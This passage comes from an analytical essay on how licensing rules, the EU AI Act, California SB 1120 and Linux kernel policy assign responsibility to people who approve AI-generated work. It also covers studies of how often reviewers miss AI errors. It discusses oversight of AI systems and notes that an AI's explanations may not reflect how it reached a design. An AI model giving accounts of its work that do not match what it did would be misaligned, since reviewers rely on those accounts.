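The BER drew on a 1990s NSPE opinion, *Use Of CD-ROM For Highway Design* (Case 98-3), in its reasoning about the plans. In that case, a chemical engineer with no experience in designing or building facilities receives an advertisement for a CD-ROM of standard designs. According to the advertisement, someone who has never designed a highway can just point to the "Highways" window and click. The engineer orders the disc and starts offering design and construction services.

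The BER found this unethical. A product that lets virtually anyone specify and cost a project does not make the buyer competent to do so, and the BER compared the product to a certificate from a diploma mill. By relying on the disc, the engineer was "self-certifying" his competence. The BER also cited Case 94-8, in which another chemical engineer took on the design of structural footings. It had decided in that case that a fellow engineer who doubted the chemical engineer's competence had a duty to question it and to report the concern to the contractor.

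AI software helps far more than a library of standard drawings because it can adapt a design to a site and answer questions about it. But the chemical engineer still could not judge the answers. If the software drew a curve too tight for the road's speed limit, the chemical engineer would miss an error that a highway engineer would probably notice.

The BER acknowledged that Engineer A in Case 24-2 was competent, but nobody took over Engineer B's review after Engineer B retired. The software replaced only Engineer B's help with writing, so a careful check of the plans became more important than it had been before.

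NCEES and North Carolina's board both apply the principle of Case 98-3 to AI. NCEES's position statement prohibits using AI to practice outside one's competence. North Carolina's guidelines advise licensees not to use it on a project unless they are already competent through education and experience. An engineer may use AI to study a new field, but has to become competent before taking on a project in it.

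### What boards now require

In *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors set three conditions for any project that involves AI. The licensee must directly control the work, oversee all the data that goes into it, and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program.

The requirement for direct control comes from the state's ordinary rule on responsible charge. The licensee should supervise both the work in progress and the final product, use their authority to change or reject either, and be able to answer questions about the decisions. The board also wants records of data inputs, processing methods, validation procedures and the licensee's assessments of the AI tool.

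It is less clear what oversight of all data inputs means. An AI model's output depends on the prompts and files that the engineer supplies, but also on its training data, which no licensee could inspect. The detailed provisions cover only data that licensees provide, which they must verify as accurate and complete, so the board probably did not mean training data. But AI software can also look things up. If it finds an outdated rainfall table on the web and uses it to size a culvert, the engineer has neither provided nor verified the table. The safest way to comply would be for the engineer to have the software list every source it used and then check the ones that matter.

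The guidelines quote the state's administrative code on control and on answering questions, but they quote no rule for the reproduction requirement. An engineer facing discipline only for being unable to reproduce an AI's output could argue that the board had created a new duty without making a rule.

NCEES's Position Statement 6.10 is less demanding than North Carolina's standard. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licensees in January 2026 without adopting it. Under the statement, professionals must independently check AI output before anyone uses it, and the results should be verifiable, with clear documentation of methods, data sources and assumptions. "Verifiable" is a looser standard because an engineer may be able to verify a design that he or she could never have produced. The statement is also vaguer about timing, since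 it calls for professionals to oversee "all critical processes" but does not require input before the document is complete. NCEES urges its member boards to develop their own guidelines or rules.

In its binding *New Architect Rules Effective June 8, 2026* (2026), the Mississippi State Board of Architecture prohibits architects from delegating critical decisions to automated systems, technological tools or AI. Architects must also retain professional judgment and responsible control over all design decisions.

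This rule emphasizes who decides, which was also what mattered in the BER's case about utility-line drawings. But the clause on AI does not specify which decisions are critical, and "technological tools" is broad enough that, read literally, it could cover an ordinary program that sizes beams. An architect could probably comply by treating the program's answer as a proposal and accepting it only after considering whether it suits the building. It would be much harder to show that an architect who accepted 300 such proposals in an afternoon had considered each one.

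Canadian guidance for architects is similar to the American advice. RAIC, the national architects' institute, says that AI does not replace architects' duty of care, professional judgment or accountability for work done under their supervision. RAIC is a professional association, so its statement, like NSPE's opinions, does not have the force of a licensing rule.

More rules may follow. In May 2026, a New Jersey legislative committee advanced a bill that would create a model policy on how licensed professionals use generative AI (Woolston, 2026, *NJ Panel Advances Bill Creating AI Rules For Licensed Pros*).

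### NCARB's review and the search for disciplinary cases

In June 2024, 150 members of architects' licensing boards attended an NCARB workshop on AI. They disagreed about how regulators should deal with AI, but came close to consensus that an architect must remain in responsible control of everything under his or her seal. According to Building Enclosure, NCARB's directors then announced plans to reassess whether the parameters of responsible control suit AI tools, and to identify best practices for using AI ethically, including whether and how architects should declare that they use it.

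By early 2026 the reassessment had not led to a proposal to change the definition. The California Architects Board's *Board Meeting* (2026) papers include the three resolutions NCARB drafted for its June 2026 meeting. They deal with recognizing British architects, updating old policies, and certifying architects who passed earlier versions of the licensing exam. NCARB's March newsletter (2026) describes work on exams, supervisor training and overlaps between the design professions, but no review of responsible control. NCARB may be continuing the review without publicizing it. Architects in states that follow the model law still have the looser 2022 definition.

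In November 2025 the California board also heard from Brian Soublet, a retired chief counsel of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, about regulating emerging technologies.

It is unclear whether any board has disciplined a licensee for sealing AI-generated work without checking it. According to the website AI Home Building, no board had disciplined anyone for insufficient AI oversight as of April 2026. This is weak evidence because the website is anonymous and the same passage states that no state board had published updated parameters for responsible control, although Mississippi's board had filed its AI rule five months earlier.

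A board could also discipline someone for AI-generated work without mentioning AI. When deficient plans are enough to prove negligence, as in the Florida case, the board doesn't need to find out whether software drew them. A count of AI cases based on published summaries would therefore probably be too low, and it would rise if boards started asking how licensees had prepared their plans.

### Tool, subordinate or outside author

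In Case 24-2, the BER asked whether AI is a new tool for engineers or something more. The answer matters because the existing rules have different requirements for using a tool, supervising an unlicensed assistant and adopting a stranger's work.

| If AI counts as | The signer has to | Where AI fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | Understand its limits, control the inputs and check the results | It can make design choices, and its answers may vary |
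| An unlicensed subordinate | Direct the work as it proceeds and keep the final decisions | It can make hundreds of choices before the signer looks |
| An outside author | Review everything fully, and in some states write an evaluation or redo the engineering | It has no license, and there may be no calculations to review |

NCEES and NCARB both call AI a tool. That label makes clear that the licensee is responsible, since people don't blame a tool for a failed design. It also lets regulators avoid judging particular products, which NCARB's directors consider outside their expertise. The directors see no precedent for limiting how architects use a tool.

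Calling AI a tool does little to define how much the signer must do. A person who uses a tool has prepared the document personally, so the rules on supervising others do not apply. An engineer who typed one sentence and received forty sheets could therefore claim to have prepared all forty. Florida's rule would still require that engineer to make or approve the important decisions, but a board in a state with only a one-line definition of responsible charge would have less to rely on.

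Understanding a tool's limits is also harder with AI. An engineer can test a conventional beam program on problems with known answers and expect it to behave the same way next month. A generative model may produce different layouts when given the same request twice, or when the wording changes slightly. Its supplier may also replace it with a new version. Tests are still useful, but the engineer has to run more of them and repeat them whenever the model changes.

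Treating AI as an unlicensed subordinate fits the way many engineers use it. They assign a task, look at the result and send it back with comments. The BER made this comparison in Case 24-2, writing that an engineer should outline guidelines and constraints for the solution, as with an intern, then challenge the recommendations and understand the results before accepting them. The Missouri court's reasoning in *Bird* also supports this approach, because it applied the supervision requirement to people without a license. The NCEES model law does not let unlicensed people make final design decisions, which is a sensible limit for AI too.

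Engineers who supervise interns rely on things that AI lacks. An intern who is unsure about a footing may ask, and can explain a choice from memory. AI software can also explain its choices, but it generates the explanation when asked, and that text may not describe how it arrived at the design. Florida requires the engineer to know the technical abilities of the people doing the work. A supervisor may learn within a year that an intern is careless with units. An AI model's abilities are harder to learn because it may be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks almost the same.

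One advantage of AI over an intern is that thousands of firms may use the same model and could share their test results, whereas only a few colleagues know an intern's strengths. But an error nobody has found may turn up in plans from all of those firms.

An engineer who requests a complete design from an AI tool and first looks at it when it is finished is much like an engineer who adopts an outside author's plans. The rules on adoption would then require a full review. In New York, the engineer would also have to write an evaluation that covers the calculations and codes. These requirements are demanding, but they are appropriate for an engineer who did not see how the design was developed.

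Many states would not allow it, however. Utah's adoption rule covers plans by licensed engineers and architects or by people exempt from licensing, and AI software is neither. A retired engineer's plans are also usually backed by calculations, soil reports and letters to the client, whereas an AI may produce a plausible beam size without having calculated anything. The reviewer then has no working to follow and must do the calculation from scratch. In California, the original engineer would share responsibility if the roof failed, but AI-generated plans have no original engineer.

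It makes more sense to classify each use of AI than the software itself, because an engineer may use the same program to convert units and to lay out a hospital's fire sprinklers. The rules for tools are enough when the engineer has specified the calculation and can test the answer. When the software chooses among engineering alternatives, the engineer should supervise it as a subordinate. An engineer who did not should review the work fully before sealing it in states that allow engineers to adopt work prepared by others, and should not seal it in states that don't.

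### Does prompting count as control?

The NCEES model rules require a licensee to supervise the preparation of a document and have input before it is complete. Every prompt is input before completion, so an engineer who types "design the drainage for this parking lot" has arguably met the input requirement. NCEES wrote that requirement for work that people do over weeks, when being involved before the end usually meant seeing the design develop.

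Suppose an engineer named Kimura needs a drainage plan for a school parking lot. She gives AI software the survey and a one-line request. Four minutes later she has twelve sheets, and she corrects three pipe sizes. The software has chosen how big a storm to design for, where the water leaves the site and whether to store some of it underground. She may not know whether it evaluated any alternatives.

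Now suppose she specifies the design storm herself and asks the software for three possible outlets. She rejects one because it would send water toward a neighbor's basement, picks another, and approves the pipe layout before the software draws the details. The finished sheets might be identical to the first set, but this time she made or judged the decisions that the others depended on, and she could explain them to a board.

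Only the second version clearly meets Florida's standard, which requires the engineer to consider alternatives and make or approve the decisions. Correcting the three pipes does not bring the first version up to that standard. Mississippi, like Rhode Island, does not treat later review and correction as responsible control, according to the Mississippi State Board of Architecture's *MSBOA Newsletter November 2024* (2024). That exclusion covers work by "individuals" outside the architect's supervision. An architect might argue that AI software is not an individual, or that it was supervised throughout. Either argument would help less under the board's new clause on AI, because the architect would still have delegated the decisions.

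Prompting counts as control when the prompts settle or test important decisions. The number of prompts is a poor measure of control, because fifty requests to move labels don't change the design, while one instruction to compare two foundations may change the whole building.

AI weakens one reason for requiring early involvement, which is that late changes are slow and expensive. If software can redraw sixty sheets in minutes, a late reviewer is much freer to insist on moving a column. The other reason still applies, since finished sheets don't show which options the designer rejected. A reviewer can ask the software for alternatives at any stage, but may not think to do so.

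A board may also find it easier to investigate control over AI than control over people, because office supervision often takes place in conversations that nobody writes down. An AI system can keep a dated log of every instruction and draft, which would show that Kimura chose the outlet on Tuesday and the software drew the pipes on Wednesday. In the earlier footbridge example, such a log would have immediately shown that Varga began his two weeks of study only after the design was finished. A log would not show whether Kimura read the drafts she approved, although approving twelve sheets nine seconds after they appeared would suggest that she had not.

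### Must the engineer be able to do the work without AI?

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors goes further than the other guidance. It wants licensees to ensure that they can fully understand and replicate the results and, "if necessary," reproduce them. Engineers must therefore be able to reproduce the work, but they do not have to redo every job. The requirement cannot mean producing the same drawings line by line, since even the software might not do that twice.

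One reason to require that engineers be able to do the work themselves is that it helps them notice omissions. An engineer who has designed many groundwater systems knows what such a system needs, and would have noticed the missing safety features in Case 24-2 by looking for them. Someone who only knows how to check what is on the sheet may approve a neat drawing of an incomplete system. The buyer of the highway CD-ROM also lacked the ability to do the work. A board could test for this ability without relying on documents by giving the engineer a similar problem and a conventional program.

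The requirement also gives engineers a reason to keep their skills. An engineer who lets AI size every beam for five years may eventually have to guess whether its designs are right. Someone also has to be able to finish the job if the software becomes unavailable halfway through a project.

The main objection to a strict reading is that the most valuable AI work may be work the signer could not have done. Suppose an AI compares 40,000 arrangements of steel for a stadium roof and finds one that is safe and 12 percent lighter than the engineer's best attempt. At one hour per arrangement, an engineer working 2,000 hours a year would need 20 years to repeat the comparison. Under a strict reading, the engineer could not use the lighter roof, even though it might be just as strong.

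The requirement has to limit the engineer to a realistic amount of time, which is too short to repeat the search through the 40,000 arrangements. If it allowed unlimited time, it would exclude hardly anything, because almost any engineer could work through them all in twenty years.

But the engineer does not need to repeat it, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 times 97 is correct. Similarly, the engineer could work out the loads independently and analyze only the arrangement the AI chose, using ordinary structural software. North Carolina's guidelines would allow this because they rule out only AI programs. The engineer could check whether the roof will stay up, which is all the public needs to know, but not whether it is the lightest possible.

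The requirement would work better if it applied to the kind of work rather than the particular output. The signer should be able to design an acceptable roof for the same stadium without AI, even if it is heavier. That ability helps an engineer notice a missing brace. NCEES's standard of independent checks and verifiable results suits the AI's own design better. Together, the requirement and the standard would permit the lighter roof and still keep the chemical engineer from designing highways.

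This compromise doesn't cover AI results that nobody can check by calculation. Suppose a model uses sensor readings from a dam to predict that one section will start leaking within two years, but gives no reason that an engineer can follow. The engineer can inspect the section, but finding it sound today wouldn't disprove the prediction. Engineers already trust instruments whose readings they couldn't produce by hand, because the instruments have been calibrated against known values. A model that had correctly predicted most leaks at similar dams would deserve some of the same trust. Under North Carolina's guidelines, however, the engineer would have to be able to reproduce the result despite that record. The engineer could still recommend closer monitoring because of the prediction, and could explain and defend that recommendation without relying on the model's reasoning.

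## AI approval rules outside engineering, and responsibility without control

People outside engineering also have to approve AI output under specific rules. The European Union's AI Act covers people who oversee high-risk AI systems. California's SB 1120, a 2024 law, covers doctors who decide whether a health insurer will pay for treatment. The developers of the Linux operating system have a rule for programmers who submit AI-written code.

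### Overseers under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring and credit scoring and AI in some products that EU safety laws already regulate. The provider, the company that supplies a system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended to July 2026.

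Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system. The design has to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. All these requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

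Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. A bank whose AI rejects 500 loan applications a day might satisfy Article 14 if an employee watches a dashboard and can step in, although EU data protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The deployer (the organization using the system) may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirmed one false match in five, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only one in 25. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a blurry image that fools one person is likely to fool the other. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing,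 migration, border control and asylum cases, where a false match could lead to arrest or deportation.

The EU AI Act does not require an overseer to hold a license. According to a compliance guide, *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, the deployer must choose people with competence, training and authority, so the employer first judges who qualifies. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, but they fall on providers and deployers. Article 14 sets no penalty for an employee who accepts everything the system produces.

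Nobody has had to comply with Article 14 yet, so there is no enforcement record to compare with that of the engineering boards. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU extended the deadlines for high-risk systems in an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026. Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

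### Doctors who deny care in California

Before paying for a treatment, a health insurer may review whether it is medically necessary. California's SB 1120 has governed the use of AI in these reviews since January 1, 2025, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2024). The text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed health professional who is competent in the specific clinical issues may decide whether care is medically necessary, and must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

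An insurer's ordinary staff may approve a request but may not deny one. It is less clear whether software may approve a request by itself. The ban covers denying, delaying and modifying care, but the next sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional, which could include approvals. The narrower reading, which would let software approve requests, makes more sense because the patient's own doctor has already judged the treatment necessary. An insurer's doctor usually does more harm by wrongly denying care than by wrongly approving it, whereas an engineer who wrongly approves a design may endanger people in a building.

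A health plan that denies care must explain its clinical reasons in writing and give the requesting doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The doctor can then call and ask why, much as a licensing board can question an engineer about a sealed design. This arrangement is better in one respect, because the doctor knows the patient and can call while there is still time to change the decision.

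The penalties in SB 1120 apply to the health plan. The director of the state agency that regulates health plans can fine a plan for each failure to follow the rules, and a willful violation is a crime (California Legislature, 2025). The law creates no new penalty for a doctor who signs denials without reading the files, but it doesn't take away the licensing authorities' existing powers over doctors.

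The deadlines may encourage shallow reviews. Plans generally have five business days to decide on a request for future or ongoing care once they have the information they need, and at most 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat. The director can fine a plan for missing a deadline or for an inadequate review. Two dates are enough to prove a missed deadline, but it is much harder to show that a doctor barely looked at a file. A plan with too few doctors could meet the deadlines by approving the requests its doctors have no time to review, but that would cost it money.

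SB 1120 also requires plans to let the state inspect the software and to review its performance periodically. The software must not "directly or indirectly cause harm", which no plan could guarantee. Reed Smith calls the law both prescriptive and vague. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) restates these requirements for insurers but does not specify how long a doctor must spend on a case or how many denials a doctor may sign in a day.

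### Programmers who sign off Linux code

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Programmers send proposed changes, called patches, to maintainers, who decide what to include. Each patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line naming a person, and the Linux Foundation says that code without a proper sign-off cannot go into the main version.

This sign-off began as a statement about legal rights. According to the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)*, kernel maintainers introduced it after a company called SCO claimed in the early 2000s that Linux used its code without permission. They wanted a record of who had submitted what and a statement from contributors that they had the right to submit their code, but that statement did not cover whether the code worked.

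Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI agent may not add the sign-off line. The person who submits the patch must sign it off and take full responsibility for it, and must also review all the AI-generated code. The same documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* requires submitters to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. A maintainer can ask for an explanation or more testing, or reject the patch. Florida and California similarly test whether engineers understand their work, but a Linux maintainer can do so before anyone uses the work.

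A programmer who ignores the rule has no license to lose and faces no fine under it. The maintainer may reject the patch without a detailed review and will probably be more suspicious of the programmer's next one.

Earlier in 2026, the Linux kernel documentation also called for contributors to disclose AI use with an "Assisted-by" tag naming the model. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10 percent of 18,533 changes to one version carried the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. The kernel developer Vlastimil Babka wrote on the project's mailing list that nobody could enforce disclosure because contributors could deny using AI. By November the documentation no longer included the requirement.

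According to a news report quoted in LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but in the cover letter instead of the permanent description of the change. LPAR objects that people who later find a serious defect will struggle to tell whether AI wrote the code. This matters for comparing the defect rates of AI-written and human-written patches, though a tag that most AI users left out would have been a poor basis for the comparison. It matters less for accountability, since the sign-off still names the person who submitted the patch.

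Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, opposed restrictions on AI tools. Linuxiac reports that he thinks developers should understand what they are doing, whichever tools they use, and that he sarcastically suggested banning compilers too. But a compiler turns a programmer's instructions into machine code by fixed rules, whereas an AI model may choose the wrong approach to the problem. Torvalds's emphasis on understanding is therefore a good reason to question the submitter closely, whether or not the patch has a tag.

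### How these approvers compare with engineers

An engineer's approval is useful partly because the law sets conditions that apply before and after signing. The approvers outside engineering meet only some of these conditions.

| | Engineer sealing plans | Overseer under Article 14 | Doctor under SB 1120 | Linux submitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested competence | Degree, experience and examinations | Competence and training, without a license | Professional license and competence in the clinical issue | No formal test, but maintainers may ask questions |
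| Involvement in the work | Supervision before completion, or a full review in some states | Ability to monitor the system in use | Review of the request and the patient's history | Review of all AI-generated code |
| Authority to refuse | Can change or reject the design | Can override or stop the system | Can approve the care instead of denying it | Can decline to submit the patch |
| Personal license to lose | Yes | No | Yes, under ordinary licensing law | No |
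| Records | Sealed documents, and in some states evidence of control or review | Automatic logs, under Article 12 | Written reasons and a named professional | A named sign-off on each change |

The California doctor's role is closest to the engineer's. The main difference is that the doctor may become involved only after software has sorted a case and recommended a denial. An engineer who first saw plans that late could not seal them in many states. Late review is easier to defend for a medical claim because the doctor can read the patient's records, which exist independently of the software.

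A Linux submitter has the most control over the work but may have no formal qualifications. The maintainers make up for this by reviewing the patch themselves, so the project does not rely on the submitter's approval alone.

The powers in Article 14 could matter a great deal or very little, depending on whether employees are willing to use them. An employee who can press a stop button technically has authority, but may hesitate if stopping the system for an hour will cost the company €200,000. Because the deployer has to assign someone with authority, a regulator could reasonably ask whether anyone had ever used the button and what happened to them afterwards.

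### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, argues that a person who works with an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only whether the valve had received power to open, but operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They believed the reactor had too much water and reduced the emergency supply. Many accounts blamed operator error, although the design of the control room had helped cause it.

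Her two main premises are that the person had little control over what went wrong and that blame still falls on that person instead of on those who had more control.

The first premise depends on the approver having reliable information and enough time and skill to use it, as well as formal authority. The operators at Three Mile Island had the authority to leave the pumps running, but they lacked reliable information about the valve.

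Suppose an insurer's software reduces a 300-page medical record to one page and omits that the patient has already tried a cheaper drug without success. The insurer's doctor reads the summary and denies a more expensive drug because the patient apparently hasn't tried the cheaper one. SB 1120 requires her to consider the patient's history. If she had the full record and an hour to read it, she deserves much of the blame. If the insurer gave her four minutes and would fire her for taking longer, she had little practical control over the result, even though the law gave her the final decision.

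The Linux submitter usually has more control. A programmer with an AI-written patch can read the code, spend another week on it or decide not to send it. It is fair to blame someone who had those choices and submitted the patch unread, unless an employer had set a quota that left no time to read.

The second premise fits the new laws less well. The AI Act and SB 1120 mainly penalize companies, which control the software and the staffing. An employer can still scapegoat the overseer, but it can't escape its own fine by doing so. Even in engineering, the law does not always punish the person nearest the error. After the Hyatt Regency collapse, Missouri's board acted against the engineers who could have blocked the connection, not the technician who had asked about it.

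Engineers are not supposed to seal designs they don't control, so Elish's warning is most relevant where an organization adopts engineering's practice of requiring a signature and holding the signer responsible, but not the rule that lets the signer refuse. To judge whether blaming the approver is fair, an investigator should find out what the approver could have discovered in the time available and who set that limit.

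### Whether human approval makes a bad system acceptable

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which people usually cannot do well. In his account, the promise of human oversight then reassures the public, helps agencies adopt systems they should not use, and shifts responsibility from the agencies and vendors to front-line staff.

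The argument depends on people being poor at catching the mistakes, and there is considerable experimental evidence on this. It also depends on the promise of oversight changing which systems agencies adopt. A benefits office example with invented figures shows why this second premise matters.

Suppose the office's staff decide 5 percent of cases wrongly. A vendor offers an algorithm that would decide 10 percent wrongly, so the office would not use it alone. The vendor points out that caseworkers will review every decision. If they catch four-fifths of the algorithm's mistakes and add none of their own, only 2 percent of decisions will be wrong, so the office buys the system. But if the caseworkers catch only one-fifth, 8 percent will be wrong, and applicants will be worse off than before because the office relied on the promise of review.

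Suppose instead that the office had already decided to use the algorithm to save money, whether or not caseworkers reviewed its output. The same weak review reduces the error rate from 10 percent to 8 percent. Applicants are still worse off than under the old system, but the review has helped them a little. Green's objection is therefore strongest where oversight persuades someone to adopt a system. This is hard to establish in a real case, because an agency that bought a system with human review may not know whether it would have bought the system without the review.

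The AI Act gives a provider less room to use oversight as an excuse than many of the policies Green criticized do. Article 14 is one of several requirements for high-risk systems, so a provider cannot hire someone to watch an inaccurate system and ignore the rest. Its particular focus is the risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements. But it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company may believe it has dealt with those risks even if its overseers miss most of the remaining errors.

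The history of SB 1120 gives Green's argument some support. California already required a licensed professional to make these denials, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but legislators still added rules about the software's data, performance and inspection. This suggests that they did not think a doctor's approval was enough protection. The added rules resemble part of Green's proposal that agencies justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that people could oversee it before adopting it.

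His objection applies less directly to Linux. Maintainers can test each patch, so the project does not have to decide whether an AI model is reliable in general. The kernel documentation also tells AI assistants looking for bugs to try to reproduce a suspected bug, test the fix and disclose anything they could not test. Reviewers then have to take less on trust, although a patch can pass every test and still contain a flaw.

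### When liability helps the signer refuse

Personal liability can give professionals a reason to demand control over the work they sign. An engineer who might lose a license over a bad bridge has good reason to insist on seeing the calculations, and can tell an impatient employer that signing without them would be illegal. If the employer needs the seal to start construction, it has to supply the calculations or find another engineer. Under this argument, holding signers responsible improves review and makes them less likely to be blamed for something they could not control.

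This works only if the signer has more to fear from approving unread work than from refusing. Suppose Osei earns $250,000 a year and her insurer wants her to sign thousands of denials unread. If doing so for a year carries a one-in-ten chance of losing her license, and the license is worth $1 million in future earnings, the expected cost is $100,000. If she refuses, there is a 50 percent chance that the insurer will dismiss her and she will spend six months finding another job, for an expected cost of $62,500. Refusing is therefore safer. But if the chance of losing her license is only one in fifty, the expected cost of signing drops to $20,000. She may still refuse out of concern for patients, but liability alone is no longer enough reason to.

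Her protection also depends on who would replace her. If every other qualified doctor would refuse too, the insurer gains nothing by dismissing her. A license can help because the same rules bind every replacement. An unlicensed overseer who refuses to approve a hiring system's decisions has less protection, since the employer can give the job to almost anyone it considers competent.

A few people willing to sign without careful review can undermine a whole profession. A doctor who spends 20 minutes on each insurance denial can complete 24 in an eight-hour day. One who signs every 20 seconds can complete 1,440, as many as 60 careful doctors. An insurer therefore needs only one doctor willing to lower their standards, and competitors that pay for careful review will have higher costs. A regulator should be able to identify such a doctor easily from the number of signatures, but only if it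 collects those numbers.

Clients can change signers in engineering too, as the builder did in the Missouri warehouse dispute. That dispute was about money, but a builder who disliked an engineer's safety objection could also replace the engineer with someone less careful than Bruce Bird. The first engineer's refusal would protect the public only if the next engineer had the same reason to refuse, or if the first one reported the problem.

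Liability can also lead professionals to limit what they take responsibility for. Truss engineers in North Carolina did this, and another engineer had to check the rest. If an AI company and the person approving its output both disclaimed responsibility for the same part of that output, nobody would have a reason to check it.

Even a strong right to refuse does not give reviewers more time. Linux maintainers can reject a patch they do not trust, and the submitter usually cannot replace them, but someone still has to read a bad patch long enough to see that it is bad. Lorenzo Stoakes, a lead kernel reviewer, gave up his memory-management duties in November 2026 because of the volume of poor AI-written patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code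 Reviews* that the project also uses AI to help with review, running several advanced models on each patch to filter out false findings.

Where an employer sets the workload, holding the employer liable may work better than holding the employee liable. A health plan that faced a large fine for every denial its doctors signed without reading would have a reason to hire more doctors, even if none of its doctors dared to complain. SB 1120 already allows fines for each failure. To fine plans for shallow reviews, the state would have to check more than the signature and the date, for instance by comparing the length of a patient's file with the time the doctor had it open.

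## Whether people asked to approve AI work catch its errors

Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight assumes that people are bad at catching an algorithm's mistakes. Recent experiments with doctors and programmers mostly support that assumption. In several, reviewers let through more than half of the AI's errors, although some specialists did much better. None of the experiments described here used engineering or architectural drawings, so applying them to engineers takes some guesswork.

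To measure how often people catch an AI's errors, researchers need to know where the errors are. They either plant errors in the AI's output or give the AI questions with known answers and use the mistakes it makes. It also helps to know how people do without the AI, because a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may not have known the right one anyway.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of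 the six cases.

The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases and the second group's in 76.1 percent. But three of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If the second group did as well on those as the first group did, it got only about 62 percent of the three cases with bad advice right. The effect on doctors who read the bad advice was probably larger, because only about 70 percent of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how many of the cases these doctors would have solved alone. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but it didn't stop bad advice from lowering accuracy.

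*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The study recorded each answer before showing the physician an AI's answer with its cited sources, and the physician could then change their own. The researchers planted no errors, but the AI made many of its own. Seeing the AI's answers still raised the physicians' average accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The study's counts also show what happened when the AI was wrong.

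| Physician's first answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Physicians answered 48 of those (52 percent) correctly on their own, but only 31 (34 percent) after seeing the AI's answer. When a physician and the AI were both wrong, the physician never went on to find the right answer.

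### Programmers and silent errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python a coding agent, an AI that writes and edits code, and six short tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

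Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the error, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the automatic checks, but in 23 cases they did something generic, such as rerunning an example that came with the task or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero, but testing a canceled charge wouldn't have revealed the error.

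In 40 cases participants tested a risk that came from the task's requirements, and 35 of those tests exposed the error, though in five of the 35 the participant looked at the evidence and didn't see what it meant. The tests were quick, so the harder part was working out what to test. An engineer reviewing an AI's drainage plan has much the same problem, since recalculating a pipe is easy but the engineer first has to suspect that pipe.

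The 39 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for programmers in general. The participants' average age was 25, and most rated their Python as intermediate. Those who called themselves advanced fixed 57 percent of the silent errors, and beginners fixed 17 percent. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that more serious work would get more checking. The result also depended heavily on the choice of errors, since participants fixed 75 percent of the refund errors but only 8 percent of the errors in another task.

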